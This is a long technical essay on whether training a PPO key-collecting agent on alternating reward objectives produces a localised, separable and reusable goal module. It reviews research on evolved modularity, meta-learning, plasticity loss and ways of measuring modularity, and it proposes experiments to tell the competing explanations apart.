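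The key agent's four-layer actor could be organised in the same way. Its early layers could work out the direction of each key, and a later layer could choose which direction to follow. Many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour, so training on alternating objectives could affect which one the agent ends up with. Kashtan and Alon suggested something similar for their own networks, where they thought repeated changes of goal guided the population to a region where good solutions to each goal lay close together. This region seemed to consist of modular networks.

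PPO may not favour such a region as strongly as evolution does. In Clune and colleagues' simulations, a round of mutation changes about two existing connection weights per network on average, so a network that can adapt by changing only a few connections has a clear advantage. PPO can adjust all of the actor's weights at every update, so confining the change to a few of them is much less of an advantage.

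Experiments on simulated gene networks also give some reason to doubt that changing objectives produces modules. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015), the researchers alternated the entire target pattern of gene activity, and modularity did not increase for any combination of parameters. They suspected this was because the whole pattern changed, but modularity did not increase when only half of the genes took part in the coevolution either.

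By contrast, *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) found that modules evolved when two target patterns partly overlapped. In its simulations, however, the same set of genes had to produce both patterns under different conditions, as happens in different parts of a body, so keeping the old pattern was part of the task. The key agent gains nothing during a purple phase from remaining able to prefer blue. The two sets of gene simulations also differed in other ways, including how they represented interactions between genes, so the difference in results may have another cause.

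### Attempts with neural networks

Kashtan and Alon also evolved small neural networks on a visual task. Each network took input from an artificial retina four pixels wide and two pixels high, and had to detect certain patterns in the left and right halves. One goal was to determine whether both halves contained a pattern, and the other was to determine whether at least one did. They reported that when the goal alternated, the networks evolved a separate module for each half and a small final part that combined the modules' outputs.

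In 2022, a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tried to repeat this experiment with Wentworth as mentor. They found tangled networks under both constant and alternating goals. Changing the mutation rate, the population size and the method of selecting parents made no difference. The team cautioned that this was not an exact replication, because they used a simpler selection method than the original and had not yet tried the logic circuits. But they argued that an effect as general as the hypothesis implies should still appear despite such small differences.

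Clune and colleagues found that alternating goals did increase modularity on nearly the same retina task, although the effect was weaker when the goals switched less often. They measured modularity by comparing the number of connections within groups with the number expected by chance. Their results suggest that the details of the experiment may matter. The Safety Camp team's failure shows that alternating goals will not reliably produce modules in every reasonable version of the task, but it does not refute the retina result.

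Clune and colleagues were mainly interested in another cause of modularity, selection for fewer or shorter connections. When they kept the goal constant and added this to selection for performance, the median modularity score after 25,000 generations was 0.42, compared with 0.18 when they selected for performance alone. The division into modules matched the two halves of the retina in 56% of runs with the added selection and in none without it. The added selection produced about as much modularity as alternating goals did at its best, and the two together produced more than either alone.

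The networks evolved with a connection cost also adapted faster to a new goal. They took a median of 3 generations to switch from "both halves" to "at least one half", compared with 65 for networks evolved without the cost. The opposite switch took 12 generations instead of 222.5. Modules can therefore make adaptation much faster, but a network that adapts quickly does not necessarily have modules.

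To explain their result, the Safety Camp team suggested that when a network repeatedly faces the same switch between goals, evolution may favour one that is fine-tuned for that switch. A non-modular network might need only a tiny change to turn an AND into an OR, even if it would adapt badly to any other new goal. A modular network is more adaptable in general but need not be the best at any single switch. The team had not tested this idea, and they thought it equally possible that their simulation was unable to find modular solutions. Clune and colleagues' results count somewhat against the fine-tuning explanation, because their networks became more modular while alternating between only two goals.

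If the explanation is right, the experiment with keys has the same weakness, because it also alternates between only two objectives. The agent could become very good at switching from blue to purple without having any internal setting that also works for yellow. The team proposed drawing goals at random from a large set that shares the same sub-problems, and never repeating one, so that evolution could not fine-tune for a particular switch. A similar experiment with keys could assign random values to all the colours in each phase, and hold back some combinations to test whether the agent adapts to them equally quickly.

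Two years earlier, the team had also suggested an experiment much like CatGoddess's. They imagined training a reinforcement learning agent in a small two-dimensional world, varying its objective while keeping the required navigation skills the same. They wondered whether this, perhaps with a connection cost, would produce an explicit module into which one could slot different objectives. They called the idea vague and thought any attempt was many months away.

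The team proposed that two goals vary modularly if there are two networks, one good at each goal, whose weights are identical outside a single module. A commenter objected that large networks often need only, say, 10% of their weights for a task, so one could change only those weights and call any two goals modular. The team accepted the criticism. The blue and purple objectives pass the test easily, since swapping the actor's blue and purple input weights is enough. But given the objection, passing proves little about what training will produce.

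Another commenter doubted that switching objectives would produce modules at all, and gave the example of a soil microbe that lives for a week. It may be born in winter or summer, and the two seasons call for different behaviour. The commenter found it more plausible that the microbe would evolve a season sensor to trigger the appropriate behaviour. CatGoddess's agent gets no cue during training about which objective is active, so it has nothing comparable to sense.

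One of the team's readers tried varying goals with gradient descent. Each input was a pair of handwritten digits, side by side, from the standard MNIST image collection. The control networks learned to predict the sum of the two digits, $x + y$, for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data. The other networks learned to predict $ax + by$, where $a$ and $b$ were random nonzero integers from −8 to 8 that changed every 10 epochs. For the last 10 epochs, $a$ and $b$ were both 1, so all the networks finished on the same task. A modular network would process each digit separately and combine the results only at the end.

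To test for this, the reader replaced one digit and measured how much the network's activations changed. If $v$ and $w$ are the activations before and after the replacement, the measure is

$$\frac{|v - w|}{\sqrt{|v|\,|w|}}$$

A lower value means more of the network's activity stayed the same. The value averaged about 0.68 over four runs with the constant goal and about 0.55 over roughly four successful runs with varying goals. In one or two other runs with varying goals, the network failed to learn anything useful.

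The reduction of about 20% is in the direction the hypothesis predicts. But the reader was dissatisfied with the measure, which would also fall if a network became less sensitive to its input without separating the digits. Leaving out the failed runs might also have affected the average. The networks with varying goals had only 10 epochs on the final task, compared with 100 for the others, so varying the goals was not the only difference between the groups. The experiment justifies running a better one, but it is too small to establish that alternating goals creates modules under gradient descent.

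Several newer papers also train networks by gradient descent, but they obtain modules in other ways. *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) comes closest to the key experiment's schedule. It alternates between two tasks, training only the current task's output layer in each phase and testing the network on both tasks after every epoch. However, the designers built the modules into the network beforehand, so the experiment can show how well a modular network copes with switching, but not whether switching would have made it modular.

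In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), modules emerge from an additional training penalty inspired by random noise. Of three architectures compared on one function-learning task, only the modularised network generalised far beyond the region covered by its training data. This result supports the idea that modules help with unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts, but it is not evidence about the effect of changing goals.

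The result most relevant to a key-collecting agent comes from *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), which applies a connection cost to reinforcement learning. As the cost increased, the agents' networks separated into modules for horizontal and vertical movement. This happened consistently in two of the three tasks. In the third, some networks divided the same way, while in others one action became disconnected from the rest of the network. As the cost rose further, the networks relied increasingly on information about the goal until they used nothing else, and beyond a certain point their returns collapsed. A reinforcement learning agent can therefore develop clear modules without alternating objectives. But these modules divided navigation by direction, so even a clearly modular agent may not keep its goal in a separate module.

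## Other reasons an old objective is relearned quickly

An agent that keeps any useful ability between phases, even just recognising keys, has a head start over a new agent. CatGoddess's comparison with learning from scratch therefore rules out only the possibility that the agent keeps nothing useful. Several other mechanisms could also make recovery quick, and changes to the experiment would affect them differently.

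### Shared skills and a new readout

Perhaps most of the network recognises and locates objects, and only the last step, which turns this information into actions, changes with the objective. The best evidence that networks can adapt this way comes from meta-learning, which trains a network to learn new tasks quickly. One popular method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), searches for starting weights from which the network can learn a new task in a few gradient steps.

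*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) investigated whether MAML works because the network's features change quickly or because they hardly need to change. The network had to sort images into five unfamiliar classes after seeing a few labelled examples of each. It had four convolutional layers, which extracted features from the image, and a final layer that assigned the class. With five examples per class, accuracy was 63.1% when every layer could adapt and 61.0% when the four convolutional layers were frozen. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the convolutional layers' activations before and after normal adaptation scored above 0.9, while the final layer's scored below 0.5.

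The same researchers then restricted adaptation to the final layer during training as well, and tested this simpler method on three reinforcement learning problems. It did at least as well as MAML on all three. In the problem where a simulated robot had to run in a given direction, its average return was 363, compared with 170 for MAML. This problem resembles the alternating keys because the agent uses the same body and skills for opposite objectives.

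The key agent might switch colours by changing only its readout, the final layer, which has 896 of the actor's roughly 98,000 weights if there are seven actions. Suppose that one unit in the last hidden layer is active when the blue key is on the left, and another when the purple key is on the left. During a purple phase, PPO strengthens the connection from the purple unit to the action "turn left". During a blue phase, it weakens that connection and strengthens the one from the blue unit. Similar changes would occur for the other positions and actions. The preference for blue would then consist of many separate connections from situations to actions, with no single setting that stores the target colour.

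This only works if the last hidden layer encodes both colours. Alternating the objectives may help with that. If the agent instead trained on the average of the two reward schemes, blue and purple keys would be worth the same, and the rewards would not train the network to distinguish them. Raghu and colleagues found something comparable when they trained a network on all their image tasks at once, without adapting it to each one. With one example per class, its features gave an accuracy of 26.5% on new tasks, compared with 32.9% for the features of a network with random weights.

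Feature reuse is less effective when the new tasks differ more from the old ones. *Meta-ticket* (2022) cites BOIL, a method that adapts the earlier layers instead of the final one and does better than MAML when the new tasks come from a different dataset. Blue and purple keys differ only in colour, so reuse should be close to its most effective for them. But MAML selects starting weights that adapt well, while CatGoddess's training only maximises return in the current phase, so the MAML results show that a network can reuse features this way but not that this agent does.

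### Weights close to both solutions

Alternation might also move the weights to a region where good solutions for both objectives lie close together. Recovery would then be quick because the weights do not have far to go. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, provide two arguments for this kind of effect. They introduced Reptile, a simple meta-learning method that repeatedly picks a task, trains on it for $k$ steps, and moves the starting weights $\phi$ part of the way towards the trained weights $\tilde\phi$:

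$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \epsilon(\tilde\phi - \phi)$$

If $\epsilon$ is 1, the new starting weights are $\tilde\phi$, and Reptile becomes ordinary training on one task after another. CatGoddess's schedule is therefore close to Reptile with $\epsilon = 1$ and 480 steps per task, except that the tasks alternate strictly and the training method is PPO.

The first argument concerns what happens when training takes several steps on the same task. Suppose it takes two steps of size $\alpha$, using a different batch of data for each. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the two batches' losses at the starting weights, and let $H_2$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the second loss. The first step changes the weights by $-\alpha g_1$, so the gradient at the second step is approximately $g_2 - \alpha H_2 g_1$. The two steps together move the weights in the direction opposite to

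$$g_1 + g_2 - \alpha H_2 g_1$$

The first two terms reduce the average loss, as in ordinary training. When the batches come in random order, the average of $H_2 g_1$ is half the gradient of the inner product $g_1 \cdot g_2$. This term has a minus sign, so training increases the inner product. When the inner product is positive, a step that improves performance on one batch also improves it on the other, so the network learns faster. With $k$ steps, the expected update contains $k$ times the average gradient and $\tfrac{1}{2}k(k-1)\alpha$ times the inner-product term, so the latter becomes relatively more important as $k$ grows.

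This does not directly explain quick switching, because both batches come from the same task. If blue and purple batches were shuffled together, then by the same algebra, training would favour weights at which learning one objective also helps with the other. But the approximation holds only when $\alpha k$ is small, and in CatGoddess's training, hundreds of updates separate one objective from the next.

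The second argument is geometric. Each task has a set of weight settings that solve it, and training on the task moves the network towards a nearby point in that set. Alternating between tasks should then bring the network close to both sets. Nichol and colleagues called this argument informal and emphasized it much less than the first, but it fits the key experiment better.

Switches can become much shorter even when no point solves both objectives. Suppose that a network has two weights, $x$ and $y$. Every point on the curve $y = 1 + x^2$ solves the blue objective, and every point on the line $y = 0$ solves the purple one. The network starts at the blue solution $(2, 5)$, and each phase takes it to the nearest solution for the current objective. The first purple phase moves it 5 units, to $(2, 0)$. The next blue phase moves it to about $(0.55, 1.31)$, so the second purple phase moves it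 only 1.31 units, and the third moves it 1.03. The switches become shorter even though neither weight is a goal module that could be set to a third colour.

In practice, gradient descent may not go to the nearest solution, and the evidence from reinforcement learning is not encouraging. Nichol and colleagues reported negative results for Reptile in reinforcement learning, because training on all the tasks together was hard to beat. *Learning Meta Representations for Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives the inner-product term for agents that learn several games. But *Towards Omni-generalizable Neural Methods for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2023) compared Reptile's approximation with the actual second-order derivatives in a route-planning problem and found that their directions did not match well.

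If closeness explains the quick recovery, an agent should switch faster after many alternations than after the first few, even if it could already walk and dodge well at the start. It should not speed up as much on a colour that was never in the cycle.

### Incomplete forgetting

A network can perform as badly on an old task as if it had never learned it, yet relearn it faster than it learned it the first time. Psychologists call this effect savings. Poor performance therefore does not prove that all trace of the earlier training is gone.

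Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, found that language models trained on documents in a repeating order can start to recover what they forgot about a document before they see it again. They trained a model with a billion parameters on 100 news articles in a fixed order, taking ten gradient steps on each, and went through the sequence five times. After the model moved on from the first article, its loss on that article rose, as expected. But during the second pass, the loss peaked at around the 60th article and then fell. By the time the model returned to the first article, it had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. This anticipatory recovery disappeared when the order changed at random on each pass.

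The researchers measured the effect by dividing how far the loss on an article fell from its peak by how far it had risen since the model last trained on that article. If the loss on an article goes from 1.0 to 3.0 and then falls to 1.8 before the article returns, the recovery score is $(3.0 - 1.8)/(3.0 - 1.0) = 0.6$. More gradient steps per article generally raised the score, and freezing more of the early layers lowered it. Language models trained from scratch showed noticeable recovery only if they were at least 512 units wide and eight blocks deep.

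The key agent cannot recover its blue behaviour in this way during a purple phase, because no single policy can do well on both objectives. The news articles did not conflict, and the model eventually learned to predict all of them. The agent's network is also much smaller than the language models that showed the effect, although the architectures are too different to compare their sizes directly.

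Other findings from the experiment may still apply. As the cycles continued, the model's internal activations for an article changed less when it trained on the other articles. A key agent's internal representation of the blue key might become similarly resistant to purple training. Yang and colleagues also reproduced anticipatory recovery in a small mathematical model with two kinds of weights. Its loss on task $i$ is

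$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert P x_i - f_i(w)\rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ is the task's data, $P$ is a matrix that changes slowly, $w$ is a vector that adjusts completely to each task, and $f_i$ turns $w$ into the target output. After many cycles, the values of $w$ for the different tasks form a loop in the order of training, so the model approaches a task's solution before the task returns. They suggested that large networks may develop similar fast, task-specific weights. This would be a division of labour of a sort, but the toy model has it from the start, so it does not show that training creates one.

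For the key agent, the most useful remnant of blue training may be that it still occasionally picks up the blue key, since PPO can only reinforce actions that the agent tries. If episodes last eight timesteps on average, each rollout contains about 2,000 of them. An agent that picks up the blue key in 5% of episodes gives PPO about 100 examples to reinforce, while one that does so in 0.1% gives it about two. If these occasional pickups drive recovery, a longer purple phase should slow relearning in the next blue phase.

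### Weight decay and the ability to learn

CatGoddess's agent needed weight decay, which may have prevented plasticity loss. A network with plasticity loss gradually gets worse at learning anything new, whereas one with catastrophic forgetting loses old skills.

Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem in PPO agents, using a setting much like the key game. Agents in a small maze received +1 for each blue jewel they collected and −1 for each red one. They trained for several rounds of 100 mazes each. One version of the experiment shuffled the inputs between rounds, and another only introduced new mazes of the same kind. In both versions, agents that kept their weights got worse from round to round relative to agents whose weights were reset each time. So even a change that preserved both the task and the useful skills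 could make an experienced network learn less well than a new one.

The loss tended to be greater in networks whose weights had grown larger. A penalty on squared weights, similar to weight decay, reduced it in every version of the experiment, while periodically resetting the final layer did not. Juliani and Ash cautioned that their analysis did not show that large weights cause the loss. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as unknown and notes that penalties on weights can sometimes worsen another symptom by reducing the variety of a network's features. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) has since proposed a theory with two causal mechanisms.

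The size of the change between tasks also matters. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) compared abrupt and gradual changes on four benchmarks outside reinforcement learning, and found much less plasticity loss when the tasks changed gradually. The key agent's reward changes suddenly, but only the values of two keys change, so the agent may face a milder problem than agents whose inputs are shuffled. Gradually lowering one key's value while raising the other's could test whether the suddenness matters.

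Plasticity loss may not explain the drops in performance that CatGoddess saw after some agents had mastered both colours. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) found that plasticity loss was greatest early in training. This is weak evidence because they used a different learning algorithm and simulated control tasks. However, the key agents usually recovered within a few phases, which also suggests that the problem was temporary.

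Preserved plasticity cannot explain the whole result. At best, it would let an old network learn as quickly as a new one, and CatGoddess's agent relearned faster than that. Weight decay may explain why the cycle can continue for many phases, but something else must make relearning faster.

### Gene networks that switch without modules

Evolution can also produce networks that switch easily without a fixed part that controls the switch. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated a population of hosts and a population of parasites, in which each individual had a network of ten genes. Hosts did best when their patterns of gene activity differed from those of the parasites, while parasites did best by matching the hosts. Under strong selection, both populations began to alternate between a pattern and its opposite, with every active gene turned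 off and every inactive one turned on.

At first, almost no single mutation could reverse the whole pattern. After many generations, about 8% of possible mutations did. The sensitive connections were spread throughout the network, and none stayed sensitive for long. When a mutation made one lose its sensitivity, another became sensitive elsewhere. Mutations in the rest of the network became less likely to disturb the pattern. Changes that reversed the pattern had become separate from changes that preserved it, but the networks did not become more modular.

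The same researchers also tried the AND and OR goals that had produced modular circuits for Kashtan and Alon, switching between them every 50 generations. Fitness recovered within about 20 generations of each switch. This time some connections stayed sensitive permanently, but modularity again did not increase.

This second test is less informative than it seems. The average network never gave the correct output for more than 75% of the 16 possible inputs. A network that always outputs 0 achieves exactly 75% on the AND goal, and one that always outputs 1 achieves 75% on the OR goal. The population could therefore have done this well by switching between always outputting 0 and always outputting 1, without computing either XOR. If it did, it had solved no sub-problems for modules to handle.

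The host and parasite simulations show more clearly that quick, repeated switching between two targets does not require a module that controls the switch. PPO may not produce the same shifting pattern, however, because evolution in these simulations usually reversed the targets with a single mutation, while gradient descent may undo its previous change to the same weights, as in the linear model of alternating goals.

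### Experiments that could separate the explanations

CatGoddess's write-up includes none of the controls below. Each control should measure how many rollouts the agent needs before it picks up the right key in, say, 90% of episodes, because average return also reflects collisions. It would help to run each control with both the agent's old critic and a new one. If a new critic removes most of the speedup in relearning, the actor may have retained little that helps it relearn.

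One test is to train one group of agents only on blue and another on alternating colours for the same length of time, then switch both to purple. If recognising objects and navigating are enough to explain fast relearning, the two groups should learn about equally fast. The alternating group should be faster if alternation brings the weights close to both solutions, or if the agent benefits from remnants of earlier purple training. However, the blue-only agents may almost never pick up a purple key by the end of their training, which would slow their learning after the switch regardless of which explanation is correct. Comparing checkpoints that pick up purple keys equally often before the switch would avoid this problem.

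Another test switches the agent to a new colour, yellow, which has only ever earned a reward of 0.1, and makes one key in every episode yellow. A reusable goal module should allow the agent to learn this objective about as quickly as it relearns blue or purple. But an agent with shared skills might also learn it that quickly, provided its network still distinguishes yellow from the other colours. Slow learning would also be ambiguous, because the alternating agent has learned to avoid yellow in every phase but blue in only half of them. It therefore needs to be compared with a blue-only agent that also switches to yellow, again starting from checkpoints where both agents pick up yellow keys equally often.

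The experimenter can also test the agent on an unrelated task, assigning an arbitrary correct action to each view of the grid and rewarding the agent for choosing it. Knowing how to reach a key doesn't help with this task. If the experienced agent has only preserved its plasticity, it should learn as fast as a new network, and if it has lost plasticity, it should learn more slowly. If it learns faster, some of its advantage on the keys probably comes from something general, such as weights of a size that makes learning easier.

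One test is to let PPO update only the first or the last layer of the actor after a switch, while the critic continues to learn normally. If updating the last layer is enough, the frozen layers must still contain the information needed to find the other key. Running the same test on a blue-only agent would show whether alternation was necessary for this. Success with the first layer would be much less informative, because swapping the blue and purple input weights always works.

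Phases of 150 rollouts instead of 15 give the agent more time to forget the other colour. If it relearns an old objective quickly because it never fully forgot it, recovery should be slower after longer phases. Skills that both objectives use should survive, but information about the unrewarded colour might not. During a purple phase, blue and the third colour are worth the same, so the agent has no reason to distinguish them, and weight decay may gradually erase the distinction.

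The table compares these predictions. "Fast" means about as fast as the alternating agent recovers a familiar colour, and "slow" means slower than that, though perhaps still faster than a new network.

| Explanation | First switch after blue only | Switch to yellow | Unrelated task | Last layer only | Longer phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared skills, new readout | Fast | Fast if the network still distinguishes yellow | Like a new network | Enough | Little change at first |
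| Weights close to both solutions | Slow | Slow | Like a new network | No clear prediction | Slower if the weights drift |
| Incomplete forgetting | Slow | Slow | Like a new network | No clear prediction | Slower |
| Preserved plasticity alone | Like a new network | Like a new network | Like a new network | No clear prediction | Little change |
| Reusable goal module | Fast only if the module forms without alternation | Fast | Like a new network | Enough only if the last layer can change the goal | Little change |

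These mechanisms can operate together, so a mixed result would be unsurprising. Shared skills and a reusable goal module are the hardest to tell apart, because both predict fast learning of a new colour and little effect from longer phases. Even the last-layer test cannot distinguish them, since a successful change in that layer could involve hundreds of separate connections or one setting that they all depend on.

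## What counts as a goal module and how it is measured

CatGoddess's hypothesis that the key agent has a modular goal representation combines three claims: the goal is localised, it is separable, and it is reusable. Each can be true without the others, and different observations would refute each one.

### Localised, separable and reusable

A goal is localised if a small, identifiable part of the network determines which outcome the agent pursues. Swapping the key agent's blue and purple input weights always changes the colour it collects, so finding a small edit that does this is not enough to show that its goal is localised. A small share of the weights should also account for the change in preference between a blue checkpoint and the next purple one. A researcher could test this by copying weights from the purple checkpoint into the blue one. If the agent keeps preferring blue until the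 researcher has copied most of the weights, regardless of the order, the change of goal is not localised.

A goal is separable if an edit can change it while leaving the agent's other abilities intact. Suppose an edit makes a blue collector go for purple keys but also raises its collisions with the ball from 2% of episodes to 20%. The edited part affects dodging as well as the goal, so the goal is not separable there. A localised goal can fail this test because the same few weights might control both the goal and dodging. A goal can also be separable without being localised. For example, the preference for purple might be a faint pattern across every unit in a layer, which an edit could reverse without affecting anything else.

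Reusability is the strongest claim. A goal representation is reusable if it can be set to a value it never took in training, such as "yellow", and the agent then uses its existing skills to pursue the new goal. A switch between blue and purple might be localised and separable but have no setting for yellow. A researcher could test for such a setting by freezing the rest of the network and using PPO to train only the suspected goal module, with a high reward for collecting yellow keys. If the agent never learns to collect them, even though the frozen layers still distinguish yellow from other colours, the module is not reusable. If it does learn, the researcher would still need a control, because training the same number of weights elsewhere might work just as well.

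Some agents have all three properties by design. For example, in agents that use successor features, the goal is a short list of numbers that a user can overwrite. In an ordinary network, researchers have to look for modules after training.

### Counting connections

The most common measure of modularity comes from network science. It treats the units of a neural network as nodes in a graph and the weights as links, divides the nodes into groups, and calculates

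$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{v,w}\left[A_{vw} - \frac{k_v k_w}{2m}\right]\delta(c_v, c_w)$$

Here $A_{vw}$ is 1 if a link joins nodes $v$ and $w$ and 0 if not, $k_v$ is the number of links at node $v$, and $m$ is the total number of links. $\delta(c_v, c_w)$ is 1 if the two nodes are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The fraction $k_v k_w / 2m$ is roughly the number of links expected between $v$ and $w$ if the graph were rewired at random with each node keeping the same number of links. So $Q$ is the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share expected there by chance.

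A network of four nodes joined into two separate pairs has two links, so $2m = 4$. Every node has one link, so the expected number of links between any two nodes is 1/4. The sum includes each pair of nodes in both directions and each node with itself, which makes four terms per group. Each group contributes $2 - 4 \times 1/4 = 1$, so the two groups sum to 2 and $Q = 2/4 = 0.5$.

If all four nodes are linked to one another and the two groups stay the same, there are six links, every node has three, and the expected number is $9/12 = 0.75$. Each group contributes $2 - 4 \times 0.75 = -1$, so $Q = -2/12 = -1/6$. Putting all four nodes in one group would give $Q = 0$. Researchers normally report the highest $Q$ that a search can find, so this graph would score 0.

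To apply the measure to a neural network, researchers must decide what counts as a link, since weights vary in size and two large ones can cancel out. The AI Safety Camp team, whose posts CallumMcDougall (2022) collected in *Selection Theorems*, compared a method based on the size of the weights with one based on how strongly a change in one unit affects another. The two methods gave very different results, and the same network could be significantly modular by one and not modular at all by the other.

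$Q$ has a more basic problem as a way to find goals, because the modules it measures need not correspond to goals. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* gives an example in a task that closely resembles the game with blue and purple keys. A PPO agent on a 4x4 grid has to reach one of two keys, and part of its input identifies the right one. When the connection cost divided the actor into modules for horizontal and vertical movement, both continued to use the input that identified the target, however high the cost.

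That input is the closest thing this agent has to a goal representation, yet it is a very poor module by these measures. The researchers define a module's isolation as the total weight of its internal connections divided by the total weight of all connections that touch it. An input on its own has no internal connections, so its isolation is 0. A group containing only that input also makes a negative contribution to $Q$. A goal has to influence every skill that serves it, so most of the connections from its representation may well go to other parts of the network. A search for densely connected clusters could therefore find the skills and miss the goal.

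### Modules that do not specialise

A network can consist of densely connected clusters without each cluster having its own function. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built networks from two modules of 25 neurons and gave each module an image of a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit or the other, depending on whether one was odd and the other even. The obvious division of labour is for each module to recognise its own digit and send the other module only the information that its digit is odd or even.

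Within a module, every neuron was connected to every other. Between the modules, the network had only a fraction $p$ of the possible connections, which the researchers could vary. The share of connections inside modules is then $1/(1+p)$, compared with 1/2 by chance, so

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

$Q$ reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the modules are not connected to each other. If $p$ is 0.1, about 62 of the 625 possible connections between them exist in each direction, and $Q$ is 0.41.

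Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a separate classifier to read each digit from one module's activity, recorded how much performance fell when they disabled a module, and checked how similar a module's activity stayed when only one of the digits changed. By all three measures, the modules were only weakly specialised even when $Q$ was above 0.4. Specialisation rose sharply only as $Q$ approached its maximum.

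The measures agreed less closely in an earlier version of the study, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, which used modules of 100 neurons. Two of its measures began to rise only when $Q$ exceeded 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the possible connections in place. A third, which counted the weights in each module that mattered for a digit, rose earlier. The threshold therefore depends on the size of the modules and on how specialisation is defined. It also depends on the number of modules, because the maximum $Q$ for $g$ equal groups is $1 - 1/g$, so the score of 0.42 that Clune and colleagues reported for their evolved networks is not directly comparable with 0.41 here.

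When both modules received both digits, they specialised only when they were too small for either to recognise both digits alone. Specialisation also disappeared when the two digits were strongly correlated. CatGoddess's actor is probably under little pressure to specialise, because its hidden layers have 128 units for a game on 16 squares and all of its first-layer units receive the whole view. This extrapolates from one artificial task and a different kind of network, but it suggests that a high $Q$ in the key agent would be weak evidence of a division between goal and skills.

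### Grouping units by what they do

A researcher can also ignore the connections and group units that behave alike. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained more than 300 simple networks to recognise handwritten digits, then scored the similarity of every pair of units in each hidden layer. Four of their eight similarity measures were upstream, meaning they compare how the units respond to inputs, for example whether their activity rises and falls together across images. The other four were downstream, meaning they compare how the units affect the network's output or its error. For each measure, they treated the similarities as links in a graph and searched for the grouping with the highest $Q$.

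Different upstream measures produced mostly similar groups of units, as did different downstream measures. But the upstream groups had little in common with the downstream ones. Training made the two groupings only slightly more alike than they were in untrained networks.

The same could easily happen in a key agent. Suppose units A and B are both active when the purple key is on the left, and A makes turning left more likely while B makes stepping forward less likely. Unit C is active when the blue key is on the left, and it makes turning left only slightly more likely. An upstream measure would group A with B, because both detect purple. A downstream measure that ignores the size of the effect would group A with C, because both promote the same action. The agent prefers purple because A has a stronger effect than C, and neither grouping isolates that difference.

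Lange and colleagues also found that $Q$ can rise for reasons unrelated to useful modules. They expected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, to lower $Q$ by spreading each function over many units, but it raised $Q$ more than anything else they tried in their basic network. Dropout made groups of units near copies of one another, which presumably helped the network work when some units were off. They described $Q$ as only a proxy for modular design.

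Weight decay also raised $Q$, though less. CatGoddess's agents needed weight decay to learn the task, so if agents trained on alternating colours had a high $Q$, the cause could be weight decay rather than the alternation. To find out, the researcher would have to compare them with agents trained on a single colour with the same amount of weight decay.

### Removing the weights that a task does not need

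Another approach starts from a sub-task and looks for the weights that perform it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, froze a trained network and multiplied each weight $w_i$ by a switch $b_i$, which could be 0 or 1. Each switch started with a 0.9 probability of being 1. Further training adjusted only these probabilities, rewarding good performance on the chosen sub-task while a penalty pushed every probability down. The weights that ended with a probability above 0.5 formed the mask for that sub-task.

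The researchers used masks to test whether networks have separate weights for different functions. They trained networks to add or multiply two numbers. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input specified which one to perform. The masks for addition and multiplication shared more weights in the first and last layers than in between, which suggests some specialisation. When a feedforward network kept only the weights in its addition mask, it tended to add even when the extra input specified multiplication.

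Csordás and colleagues also asked whether a network uses the same weights when it performs the same function in two places. A network had to calculate $a + b$ and $c + d$, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. A feedforward network received the pairs one at a time, so it could have used one set of weights for both. But when they removed all the weights in the mask for $a + b$, accuracy on that sum fell from 100% to 20% on average, while accuracy on $c + d$ stayed at 94%, so the network had learned addition separately for each pair.

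The same thing happened when they trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled. The network could have learned a new first layer to undo each scrambling and reused its later layers. But it shared few weights between tasks until it ran out of unused ones. Csordás and colleagues suggested that sharing is difficult because the weights that carry information to a module also transform it, and the module needs that information in a form it can use.

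If this happens in the key agent, it may have learned to walk to blue keys and to purple keys separately. Neither experiment settles whether it did, because the two colours enter through different inputs, as in the double addition, but lead to the same actions, as with adding and multiplying. An agent with one general walking skill would need its early layers to describe a blue key two squares to the left in the same way as a purple key there. It would also need a setting that chooses which description is passed on, and that setting could be a reusable goal. An agent with two separate walking skills could switch between them by strengthening one and weakening the other, but it would have no learned skill for walking to yellow keys.

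A researcher could find a mask for collecting blue keys in a blue checkpoint and a mask for collecting purple keys in the next purple checkpoint, then count the weights the two masks share. The result would need a baseline because, as *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* points out, masks can find subnetworks that perform well even inside a random, untrained network. A mask may therefore create an ability by removing weights instead of finding one that was already there. Removing weights can also mislead because an agent that no longer collects purple keys may have lost its preference for purple or its ability to detect the keys.

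### Two networks that differ in one submodule

The AI Safety Camp team's definition compares two whole networks, one good at each objective, and requires their weights to match outside a single submodule. The team took "good" to mean the lowest possible loss, in networks with more weights than they need. The team argued that such networks should be expected because they reduce the search needed after the objective switches. If the submodule contains a tenth of the weights, learning has to search only a tenth as many dimensions.

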